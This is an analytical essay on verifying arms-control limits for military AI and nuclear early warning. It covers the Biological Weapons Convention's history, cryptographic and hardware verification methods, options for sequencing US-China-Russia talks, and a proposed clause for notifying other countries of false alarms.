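The Biological Weapons Convention is often cited as a warning against agreements without verification. It opened for signature in April 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of the programme to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged its existence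 in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet other governments took well over a decade to understand its scale. A team writing forbidden targeting software could be far smaller and wouldn't need a laboratory that might leak. Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used in civilian life and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there.

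Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence work and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe a very similar problem.

The convention's history also includes a counterpoint to the warning. Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed and without asking for anything in return. The United States needed no inspections to persuade it, because his government already thought such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones.

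The same reasoning applies to some rules for early warning. In the earlier example, cheating had a 20% chance of success and cost 0.5. If success were worth 2 instead of 30, the expected gain would be 0.4, which is less than the cost, so a country would lose by cheating even if nobody were watching. Breaking a rule that countries test their warning software properly may bring a similarly small gain, whereas a ban on drones that hunt mobile missiles would be much more tempting to break.

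However, governments don't always see their interests the same way. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so Nixon's reasoning should have applied to it too. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said he had believed the United States was still making such weapons. A government that feared a surprise attack might similarly decide that automating its retaliation was worth the risk, especially if it thought its rivals had already done so.

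An unverified promise about warning software could still be useful if neither side gave up anything important in return. If Russia broke its promise, the United States would be in no more danger than if Russia had never made it, provided American officials hadn't relaxed their own precautions because of it.

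## Could cryptography and secure hardware prove compliance?

A country might be willing to prove that its warning software follows a rule, but not to show anyone the code. Cryptographers can prove some facts about data without revealing the data, which could help verify limits on military AI. However, these methods can't establish that the data were true. Physicists have worked on the similar problem of letting an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning how it works.

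### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Suppose a treaty requires Russia to dismantle 100 warheads. American inspectors would want to check that the objects Russia presents are real warheads, but close measurements would reveal their design. One solution is an information barrier, an automated instrument that measures the object and displays only "valid" or "invalid". But Russia might tamper with the electronics to pass a fake, and the inspectors might use them to spy. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports that engineers have found it difficult to build a barrier that both sides trust.

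Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which nobody measures the secret during the inspection. It uses a neutron beam, which passes through a warhead in a pattern that depends on its shape and materials, and detectors in which neutrons create bubbles. The bubble counts here are illustrative:

1. Both sides agree on the total that each detector should show, say 1,200 bubbles. This is what the beam would produce with nothing in its way.
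2. The host exposes the detectors in private beforehand. If a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles at one spot, the host preloads that detector with 700.
3. The inspector picks a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. The inspector then decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with the reference and which goes with the object under inspection.
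4. The beam passes through both. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, give or take some random noise. The inspector learns nothing about the design, because the totals are the same everywhere.

A fake that let through enough neutrons for 650 bubbles would produce a total of 1,350. The host could hide this by preloading detectors with 550 bubbles, but can't predict which detectors the inspector will put behind the fake. Philippe and colleagues calculate that if there are ten objects including the reference, and a mismatch has a 10% chance of passing unnoticed, a cheating host would escape detection at most 19% of the time. A second independent round would cut this to about 4%. Cheating could also expose the host's secrets, because the totals would no longer be uniform.

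The researchers tested the idea on aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. They could confirm a matching arrangement and detect significantly different ones, but they have not yet shown that the method works on a real warhead.

The method also requires a genuine warhead for comparison. Software has the same problem, since it is easy to show that two programs are identical but much harder to agree that the reference program follows the rules.

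### Sealing software and records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of characters. In Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, a common function called SHA-256 reduces the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing one comma would produce a completely different string. Nobody can work back from the string to the text or, in practice, find a second text with the same string.

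A country can therefore give its rival the hash of a program, called a commitment, without handing over the program itself. Inspectors can later hash the program again to tell whether it has changed. The country should add a long random number to the data before hashing. Otherwise, its rival could hash every likely version of a short record, such as "approved by operator 7", until one matched.

A matching hash proves that a program is the same one the country committed to, but not that the program is safe or that the weapon is running it. Hash functions are mature and widely used, but governments may distrust a rival's standards. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, therefore combines American and Russian hash functions, so that the commitment remains secure as long as either function does.

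Commitments can also protect a log. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering entry 40 would change the hash of every later entry. Once a rival holds the hash of entry 100, the country can't secretly alter, remove or reorder any of the first 100. But it could still have written false entries from the start. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, similarly explains that a timestamped hash can show when a test record existed and that nobody has altered it, but not that the test was any good.

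Perry proposes a chained log for every nuclear warhead, with entries from the inventory databases that the United States and Russia already keep. Researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Perry expects the databases to be accurate because a country that falsified them might lose track of its own weapons, and foreign intelligence agencies might notice the discrepancies. The first reason, the risk of losing track, is much weaker for records of drone attacks, because an army can leave out a forbidden attack without losing information it needs.

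*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes recording attacks by uncrewed weapons and outlines how hashes could protect the recordings. Each control console would contain a "glass box" with publicly known hardware and software. When the operator ordered an attack, the box would hash the recording and note the time. Inspectors would collect the hashes during visits.

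A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired and receive the hash from the console. If the weapon fired before the operator gave the command, the command couldn't have caused the attack. A missing hash would also be suspicious, although jamming might explain it. Gubrud and Altmann think that anyone who stole the inspectors' collection would get only "strings of gibberish". This seems too optimistic, because the times alone would reveal how often a country attacked and when. Gubrud and Altmann presented the scheme as an early sketch.

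### How many records should inspectors open?

Suppose a country commits to records of 1,000 attacks, of which it has falsified 10. Inspectors then choose 100 at random and ask to see them. Each false record has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Inspectors would have to open about 260 records to have a 95% chance. The number depends heavily on how many records are false:

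| False records among 1,000 | Chance of finding one by opening 100 | Records to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | About 260 |
| 50 | More than 99% | About 60 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching routine cheating but can easily miss a single violation. The inspectors must choose the sample after the country has committed to all the records, or the country could correct the ones they had picked. They must also be able to recognise a false record, because a convincing staged video of an operator approving an attack would still have a valid hash.

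Sampling also can't detect attacks left out of the records. If the country carried out 1,050 attacks and committed to records of only 1,000, inspectors could open every record and find nothing wrong.

They would need evidence from outside the log. For example, a unit that received 1,200 missiles and has 150 left should be able to account for 1,050. If its log records only 1,000 launches, 50 missiles are missing. The unit might have lost them to enemy fire or accidents, so the gap would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

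Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that an early safeguards system, designed around declared nuclear sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In every case, though, others discovered the weapons programme, or the country abandoned it, before it had a bomb. In a follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann count on national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to threaten a country's strategic security. That is plausible for a large fleet of autonomous weapons but much less so for 50 unrecorded attacks.

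### Which program is running?

Hashing a program that a country hands over doesn't show what its weapons are running. Attestation tries to close this gap with evidence from the device itself. A typical version works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip.
2. When the device starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it.
3. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
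4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The random number prevents the country from replaying an old answer. If everything matches, a chip with the right key reported approved software after the inspector sent the request. The country could still load different software an hour later, so the inspector would have to keep repeating the check.

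*KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative AI under regulatory rules, extends attestation from the program to each step of its work, including every call to the AI model. It also ties the rules in force to the instructions they came from, so nobody can later swap in more permissive rules. A similar design for a drone could perhaps show that the setting requiring an operator's approval was on during a particular attack.

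Even so, attestation can't show that the chip controls the weapon. A country could fit a drone with a compliant chip that passes every check and use a second computer to choose the targets, so inspectors would have to examine the wiring too.

Attestation is already a commercial technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some of the necessary security features are common in AI chips. But a commercial chip mostly has to resist hackers and dishonest cloud companies, whereas a government could take its own weapon apart in a laboratory and spend years trying to extract the key. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect existing commercial designs would often be too insecure for this purpose.

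### Proving that an approval followed the rules

A zero-knowledge proof shows that secret data satisfy a public rule. Suppose the rule is that an authorised officer must approve each attack at least 20 seconds after the target appears on the screen. A country commits to the attack record, then runs a program that produces a short proof from the record and the rule. Its rival can check the proof against the commitment without learning the officer's name, the target or the location. If the record breaks the rule, the country can't, in practice, produce a proof that passes.

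Perry uses this technique to prove that each change in a warhead's log follows the treaty, for instance that a warhead hasn't moved to an undisclosed site. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching similar proofs to the actions of AI agents. Someone first has to write the rule as a precise logical condition. That works for "at least 20 seconds" but not for the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a computer can't check whether judgment was appropriate. Even proof that 20 seconds passed wouldn't show that the officer was paying attention.

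Reused approvals are another difficulty. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a proof of concept for showing, without revealing the request, that someone authorised an AI agent's action. The cryptographic proof does not cover whether the approval is still fresh, because that depends on information that keeps changing. Unless a separate system tracked used approvals, a drone could attack the same place twice on one officer's approval.

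Zero-knowledge proofs already protect payments in the cryptocurrency Zcash, and Perry takes this as a sign that they are ready for arms control. The mathematics is probably ready, but a military record can be wrong about an attack, whereas a cryptocurrency's ledger can't be wrong about who owns the money, because it determines ownership.

This limitation would also affect rules for early warning. As earlier examples showed, two sensors give much weaker confirmation if they share software. In principle, a country could commit to lists of the programs behind its satellites and its radars, then prove that the lists have no hash in common. But a trivial change to a shared program would give it a second hash, so the country could pass the check even though any fault in that program would affect both systems.

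### A launch interlock small enough to prove

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a design has a stated property for every possible input. It would suit a launch interlock, a simple device that blocks a launch unless certain conditions hold. Engineers would give the verification software the interlock's design and a property such as "no launch signal unless both officers have turned their keys and the order is authentic". If the software could not prove the property, it would often return an example that breaks it.

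Ordinary testing is less reliable than a proof because a proof covers every case, and there are too many to test individually. An interlock with 40 on-off inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, so testing 1,000 a second would take about 35 years.

Mittelsteadt's proposal in *AI Verification* would suit this approach. He divides a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors can examine, and "quarantine zones", which may contain secret software and which inspectors assume contain AI. A small checkpoint between the zones filters commands. On a drone, the checkpoint could accept coordinates from an AI navigation system but reject an order to fire unless it came from a human operator. Inspectors would examine the checkpoint and the weapon-release system and could ignore the rest of the drone's code.

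Mittelsteadt wants the checkpoint's code to be simple enough for inspectors to understand. A formal proof would give them stronger assurance. He offers the idea as a starting point for engineers and warns that the parts of existing weapons may be too interconnected for it. Armed forces would therefore probably have to design checkpoints into new weapons.

Formal verification is mature enough to use on small, critical programs. Aarne and Petrie mention seL4, a small operating-system core with mathematical proofs of correctness, as a promising open-source model. They think software and the logical design of chips are much easier to verify than physical protection against tampering.

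The proof applies only to the design, so inspectors still need evidence that the installed device matches it and that no wire bypasses it. Engineers also have to state the right property. They can define "both keys turned" exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of what a missile looks like in an infrared image, so they can't prove in the same way that a classifier will always recognise one. Even a perfect interlock wouldn't stop an authentic order based on a false alarm.

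### Data centres are easier than weapons

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns frontier AI, the large general-purpose models that companies train in data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as a promising thing to monitor, partly because advanced AI requires it.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. The first relies on security features inside the chips. The second uses network taps to copy the data passing between them, and the third uses sensors to measure physical signs of activity such as power consumption. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

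With the sensors, inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on trusted computers and check that all the declared work together accounted for the data centre's activity. They could notice if a data centre declared only 80% of the computing that its power use implied. But if their estimate had a 2% margin of error, the owner of 10,000 chips could use 200 of them for undeclared work, which might be plenty for a specialised military program.

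Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and say that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They also expect that countries could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear, especially when only a few people know the secret.

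*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and concluded that finding hidden computers would be the first task to become unmanageable as the necessary facilities shrink. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 advanced chips. Ten such chips would draw about a thousandth as much power and fit easily in an ordinary building. The research group Epoch AI has located facilities housing just 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites.

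Even for data centres, much of the technology doesn't exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One of these is a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations, which Ansari cites estimates would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Software that identifies AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

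A drone is a harder case because its owner can take it out of the inspectors' sight. Aarne and Petrie consider putting a secure processor beside a drone's AI chip, which could show that the drone required a human in the loop or even enforce that rule. They call this "quite speculative". Engineers would have to turn the rule into something a machine could check, and stop the army from replacing the processor with an unrestricted one when war began. The rival would also need to confirm that the processor was properly connected without learning too much about the drone. Aarne and Petrie think verification could still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped taking part, but this would do little to help a country whose rival had stopped in order to attack.

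*AI Verification* suggests monitoring a drone's electromagnetic emissions instead. A sensor would learn the normal pattern and report any change in the software, without revealing the code. Researchers using a similar method have detected malware more than 99% of the time. A drone would be a much noisier setting, because radar jammers, nearby power lines and ageing chips can affect the emissions. The United States might also worry that a Chinese sensor on its drones was gathering other information.

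A missile-warning centre at least stays in one place and has a steady power supply, but nuclear powers are even less likely to accept a rival's sensors there. Commitments would be easier to accept because the country could calculate the hashes itself and keep the code secret. If it released records after a false alarm, the rival could use the hashes to check that the country hadn't rewritten them since the incident. This seems the most realistic use of cryptography in early warning, though the rival would have to trust that the records were complete.

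### Rival chips, secret copies and updates

Verification hardware is only as trustworthy as its makers. A chip from a rival country could contain a hidden flaw that lets its maker forge an attestation or disable a weapon. Publishing the design would help, but some flaws would still be hard to see. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

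Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the chip together, or build one each and connect them so that the device locks if their outputs differ. If the United States and China each supplied a chip, Russia could trust the pair as long as it didn't think the two countries were colluding. But armed forces would be reluctant to use such a device in a weapon, because a small fault in either chip could disable it in battle.

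Inspectors could also take random chips apart. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Random testing would therefore work better for large data centres than for small numbers of specialised weapons. Ansari argues that verification hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, rather than make it impossible. Inspectors would still have to return to check the hardware for signs of tampering.

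Secret duplicates are harder to detect. A country could show inspectors 100 compliant drones and hide another 100, or run approved warning software in one bunker and forbidden software in another. Proof that the inspected systems comply reveals nothing about the hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that only a few companies can make the essential parts of advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track production of those chips. Their analysis excludes ordinary processors, which can run the software in many small drones. Where those processors are used, a country would have to rely on intelligence, wreckage and defectors.

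Software updates complicate verification even when everyone is honest. Correcting a single line changes a program's hash as completely as removing human approval would, so inspectors could not tell the two apart from the hash alone. Freezing the software would make verification easier but leave known faults in place, which would be a poor trade-off for missile warning. It would be better to freeze only the interlock or checkpoint and let engineers update everything around it. Inspectors would then need to return only when that small component changed.

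Secret code is the problem that cryptography handles best, but a rival can still learn from the timing of commitments. If Russia sent a new hash whenever it changed its warning software, the United States would know when each change happened and might guess that it was a response to a new American missile. Russia could avoid this by sending a commitment every day with a new random number, so that the hash changed even when the software didn't. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. For example, better analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more secrets from the same data.

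## In what order could talks proceed?

The Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no agenda, so the three governments still have to decide what to discuss first. Some specialists would begin with a joint statement of principle, others with channels for reporting incidents, shared definitions or limits on nuclear forces. Many smaller countries would rather write a treaty themselves and let the great powers join later.

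Two Chinese demands complicate all of these plans. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it wants all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make the same promise. It also wants the United States and Russia to cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits. According to ECFR, China's 2025 white paper on arms control acknowledges an interest in reducing nuclear risks but proposes no-first-use as the way to do so. Critics call that promise unenforceable.

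Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports that some Chinese experts see no-first-use as a remedy for the dangers of AI, because it would simplify nuclear command and relieve the time pressure on leaders. This holds for a country that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, but a country can promise never to strike first and still rely on launch on warning. If its software misidentified sunlight as missiles, the country could start a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its promise. China's "early warning counterstrike" posture, as the Pentagon describes it, carries this risk.

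### A statement first, the details later

Tianjiao Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, would start with a statement by leaders. He wants the United States and China to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons, then resume talks on strategic stability and compare what each means by the phrase. The day before the Shenzhen summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, published *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026). It called for all three leaders to commit to "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and agree on senior channels for discussing AI, but they did neither.

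The best reason to begin with leaders is that Chinese officials wait for direction from the top. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response. She was explaining why hotline calls go unanswered, but officials are probably just as cautious about technical talks. Once Xi has endorsed a principle, they can discuss it more safely.

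The danger is that the details never follow. Former US officials told ChinaTalk that the Biden–Xi statement was only a starting point. Two years later, the two governments have published no joint account of what human control requires.

China's demands for a no-first-use pledge and for American and Russian cuts are a small obstacle here, because Xi accepted the Shenzhen declaration, which contains neither.

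### Incident channels first

In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings published a pair of papers, *Advancing human control of military AI*. The papers came out of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them.

Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

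Jiang wants red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software reacted automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the reaction for an attack, the first government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

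Sisson's rule would work better with Jiang's hotline, because the rule could make an accident harder to explain. If both countries have promised that only humans will start attacks on nuclear networks, a country that finds an intruder in its own network has more reason to think that somebody ordered the attack.

The rule would also leave each country free to attack the other's nuclear command system, provided a person gave the order. In May, Jiang had proposed that Washington and Beijing explore a broader commitment not to attack AI systems within each other's NC3 at all, including by corrupting their data. He acknowledged that some of these networks also serve civilian or conventional military purposes, so the two sides would have to work out which parts were off limits. The United States would find this commitment hard to accept, because it has plans to disable enemy missiles before launch,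 partly by cutting their links to commanders.

ECFR suggests starting with an agreement between the United States, Russia and China to notify one another before launching certain missiles and space rockets. China would also set up its own version of the American and Russian risk reduction centres. NTI prefers a US-Chinese agreement on test launches. Both countries already have agreements with Russia, so this would cover all three pairs. A two-way agreement is easier to negotiate, but a three-way one could apply the same rules and message formats to everyone. China has voluntarily told Washington about Pacific tests even though the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so neither of China's demands need block the idea, but its reluctance to accept an obligation is a larger problem.

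### Rules for encounters between machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre want to prevent some incidents as well as explain them. Their *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 naval agreement. The new agreement would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near one another, and provide for advance information about deployments in disputed areas and a way for officers to consult.

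Because outsiders can see what a boat does but not its code, Horowitz and Scharre would write rules about behaviour, ideally ones that a country would harm itself by breaking. One possible rule is that an autonomous craft never fires unless fired upon. That rule would have prevented the imaginary battle in the strait, where one navy's boats fired at anything that approached too fast. It would be harder to keep if the first shot usually destroyed its target. During the First World War, navies abandoned older rules on attacking merchant ships because a submarine that surfaced to obey them was easy to sink.

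Horowitz and Scharre suggest three other measures for autonomous systems, each with a drawback:

- Armed forces could mark their craft with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. A rival might misread the signal, and the owner might lie.
- Countries could keep autonomous craft out of certain areas. The most dangerous areas are often disputed, so withdrawing from one might look like giving up a claim to it.
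- Governments could publish how they test military AI, without technical details. This might help a rival to build better weapons.

For missile warning, the drawback of the last measure mostly disappears, because the United States is safer if Russian and Chinese warning software works well.

Tom Shugart sets out an order for such measures in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The United States and its allies would first announce rules for their own uncrewed craft. Washington would then negotiate a few small additions to its maritime agreements with China, and finally a fuller set of rules, including a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed ships and aircraft. He expects this to take between five and 15 years. Beijing can't veto an allied announcement, but it might refuse to adopt rules that its rivals had written.

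Shugart would base the rules on what sensors can confirm, such as a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts. He doubts that anyone could readily verify whether a craft was operating autonomously or carrying a nuclear weapon, so his proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft would not meet his own standard.

Even well-written rules of this kind have limits. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, yet their troops fought there in 2020 and some died. Shugart thinks the agreements may have limited the deaths, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns. He would also let either side suspend most of the rules at any time. This makes the rules easier to accept, but suspending them during a crisis would alarm the other side.

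There is still little research on this subject. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that a participant in one workshop believed people had spent more hours on the question that day than in all the time before. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible.

### Definitions first

Other specialists think a promise does little until both sides agree on what its words mean. In a September paper, Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

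Jiang's own account of human control shows how easily this could happen. In May he wrote that its aim was to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so secure the national leadership's absolute control. The Soviet Perimeter system, which relied on a few officers in a bunker, would probably fail under that definition, though it would pass under one that required only a human decision. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) likewise identifies control led by the Communist Party as one of the main principles in Chinese debates.

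Progress on definitions has been slow. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams compiled parallel lists of terms, one American and one Chinese. The American list is in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* reported in October 2025 that the two sides had still not agreed on a common glossary, and that the American list did not include "meaningful human control".

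China may also prefer to stay vague. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that it uses ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security. Its defence ministry said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), but this leaves China free to decide which systems are relevant. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives American commanders similar freedom.

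Requiring a complete glossary before talks start would therefore be unwise. Negotiators could instead define only the terms that a particular rule needs. A launch notice, for example, requires a definition of "launch" but not of "autonomy". Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, suggests beginning with a technical discussion that ranks the risks, an idea she takes from Sisson. The ranking would at least show which definitions were worth arguing about. China's nuclear demands have no obvious bearing on this work, although no-first-use also needs a definition, because it is unclear whether it permits launch on warning.

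### Nuclear limits first

Daryl Kimball calls a dialogue on risks "useful but woefully insufficient". In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he proposes that Britain, France and the three powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia would negotiate a successor to New START.

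Limits on nuclear forces could also make AI less dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems. If China fears that American missile defences could stop its retaliation, a promise about software would not remove its reason for automating. Horowitz recommends confidence-building measures, including possible agreements on human involvement in early warning, but his argument is also a good reason to limit nuclear forces.

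China's demands are the biggest obstacle to this sequence. Under Kimball's freeze, Beijing would have to stop building before Washington and Moscow had cut anything. A US-Russian agreement on reductions would partly meet China's demands, but the United States is reluctant to cut while China builds.

ECFR describes a limit that might suit China better, New START's old cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes that China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. All three countries could therefore promise to respect it. For the same reason, the promise would hardly restrain China's build-up, which Washington wants to do above all. ECFR also warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. But Shugart writes that China tends to see trust as a condition for verification, while Western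 governments usually hope that verification will build trust.

Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of treaties can work for three nuclear peers, and has begun a project to find measures where AI and nuclear weapons overlap. It thinks agreement may be easier there than in either field alone, and wants proposals that China could support. China can cite its smaller arsenal to refuse nuclear limits, but it can't make a comparable argument about AI, where it is one of the two leading countries. Perry World House has only announced the project, so it is not yet clear whether such measures exist.

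### A treaty that the great powers join later

A treaty written without the great powers could set stricter rules than they would accept, and perhaps put pressure on them later. The usual precedent is the 1997 mine ban, which none of the three has joined.

The United States and China have avoided even weaker commitments. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both declined to join a summit declaration on the responsible military use of AI, although the Chinese delegate told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He would like the United States and China to discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define.

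Some Chinese scholars prefer a narrower treaty. One, quoted by Fudan University, wants countries to agree first on minimum human control over the most dangerous lethal uses, with rules that inspectors can verify, instead of calling for a total ban.

Starting without the great powers makes more sense for autonomous weapons than for early warning. An autonomous weapons treaty among 100 countries would affect many armies, but a treaty on nuclear warning software that no nuclear power joined would regulate nothing. Adding a no-first-use pledge to the warning treaty to attract China would also give the United States and Russia another reason to stay out.

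### A clause for false alarms

An update of the 1971 accidents agreement is a useful test of the incident-channel approach. The existing duty to report "unidentified objects" doesn't clearly apply when software has identified sunlight as a missile. No government has proposed the following wording, but a new clause could read:

> If a Party raises the readiness of its nuclear forces because its warning system reports a missile attack, and its officers then judge the report to be probably false, the Party shall notify the other Parties within five minutes of that judgment, even if it does not know the cause. It shall state when the report began, which measures it took and when it will reverse them. It need not identify the sensor or the software.

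The clause deliberately leaves out AI, because officers won't know within five minutes whether AI was at fault.

Suppose a new American classifier reports five missiles rising from a Chinese silo field. Strategic Command tells bomber crews to start their engines. Four minutes after the report, the warning teams say they have low confidence in it because a second satellite has detected nothing. The messages would then go as follows.

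| Deadline | Who calls whom | Message | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 9 | US centre to the Chinese and Russian centres | We have had a probable false alarm. Bomber crews have started their engines | The system made an error, and officers soon doubted it |
| Minute 14 | Chinese and Russian centres to the US centre | Message received | How quickly each centre can answer |
| One hour after the alarm ends | US centre to both | The engines are off | Little that satellites might not see |
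| Seven days | US centre to both | The cause, if known, or that the search continues | Perhaps a weakness in the warning system |

Russia also receives the messages because it might notice the bombers too. To meet the first deadline, the warning centre would need permission to send a prepared message without waiting for the president or the State Department. The seven days leave time for a slow investigation like NORAD's in June 1980.

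The clause is meant to reassure the country that sees the bombers, and it would do much less for the country whose warning system has raised the alarm. American officers could ask Beijing whether it had attacked, but an attacker would also say no, so a denial would barely change the odds that the attack was real. A reply that China had just launched a space rocket would be more helpful, because the Americans could check the time and place of the launch against their satellite data.

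There are three serious objections. First, a country planning an attack could send a false notice to explain why its forces were moving. The rival should therefore trust the notice only as far as it can see those forces stand down, which is easier to confirm for bombers than for missiles in silos. Second, an enemy that had fed false data to the warning system would learn from the notice that its trick had worked. The country could withhold the alarm's cause, but it couldn't hide the alarm itself without breaking the rule. Third, if officers fully believed the alarm, they wouldn't send a notice.

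Washington and Moscow could adopt the clause as an addition to the 1971 agreement. China would need a new agreement and a centre whose duty officers could answer on their own authority. The countries could test the centre with unannounced practice messages. If it answered 20 in a row within five minutes each, the United States could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 14% of messages in ordinary times. China might still stop answering in a crisis, as it did over the balloon in 2023.

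### Grading the measures

In the table, the need for verification is high where a country would lose a lot if its rival cheated. The last three columns estimate how likely each government is to accept each measure. These estimates are judgements based on the governments' past behaviour, because they have taken no public position on most of the measures.

| Measure | Cost to military advantage | Need for verification | Washington | Moscow | Beijing |
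|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that humans decide on nuclear use | Low | Low | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| National reviews of nuclear safeguards | Low | None | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Three-way launch notices | Low | Low | Likely | Likely | Doubtful |
| Notices of false alarms | Low | Low | Possible | Possible | Doubtful |
| Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft | Medium | Medium | Possible | Possible | Possible |
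| Human authority over cyberattacks on NC3 | Low | Medium | Possible | Unclear | Possible |
| No cyberattacks on NC3 | High | High | Unlikely | Doubtful | Possible |
| No nuclear weapons on reusable uncrewed craft | Low | Medium | Likely | Doubtful | Possible |
| Limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Medium | High | Doubtful | Possible | Doubtful |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | High | High | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

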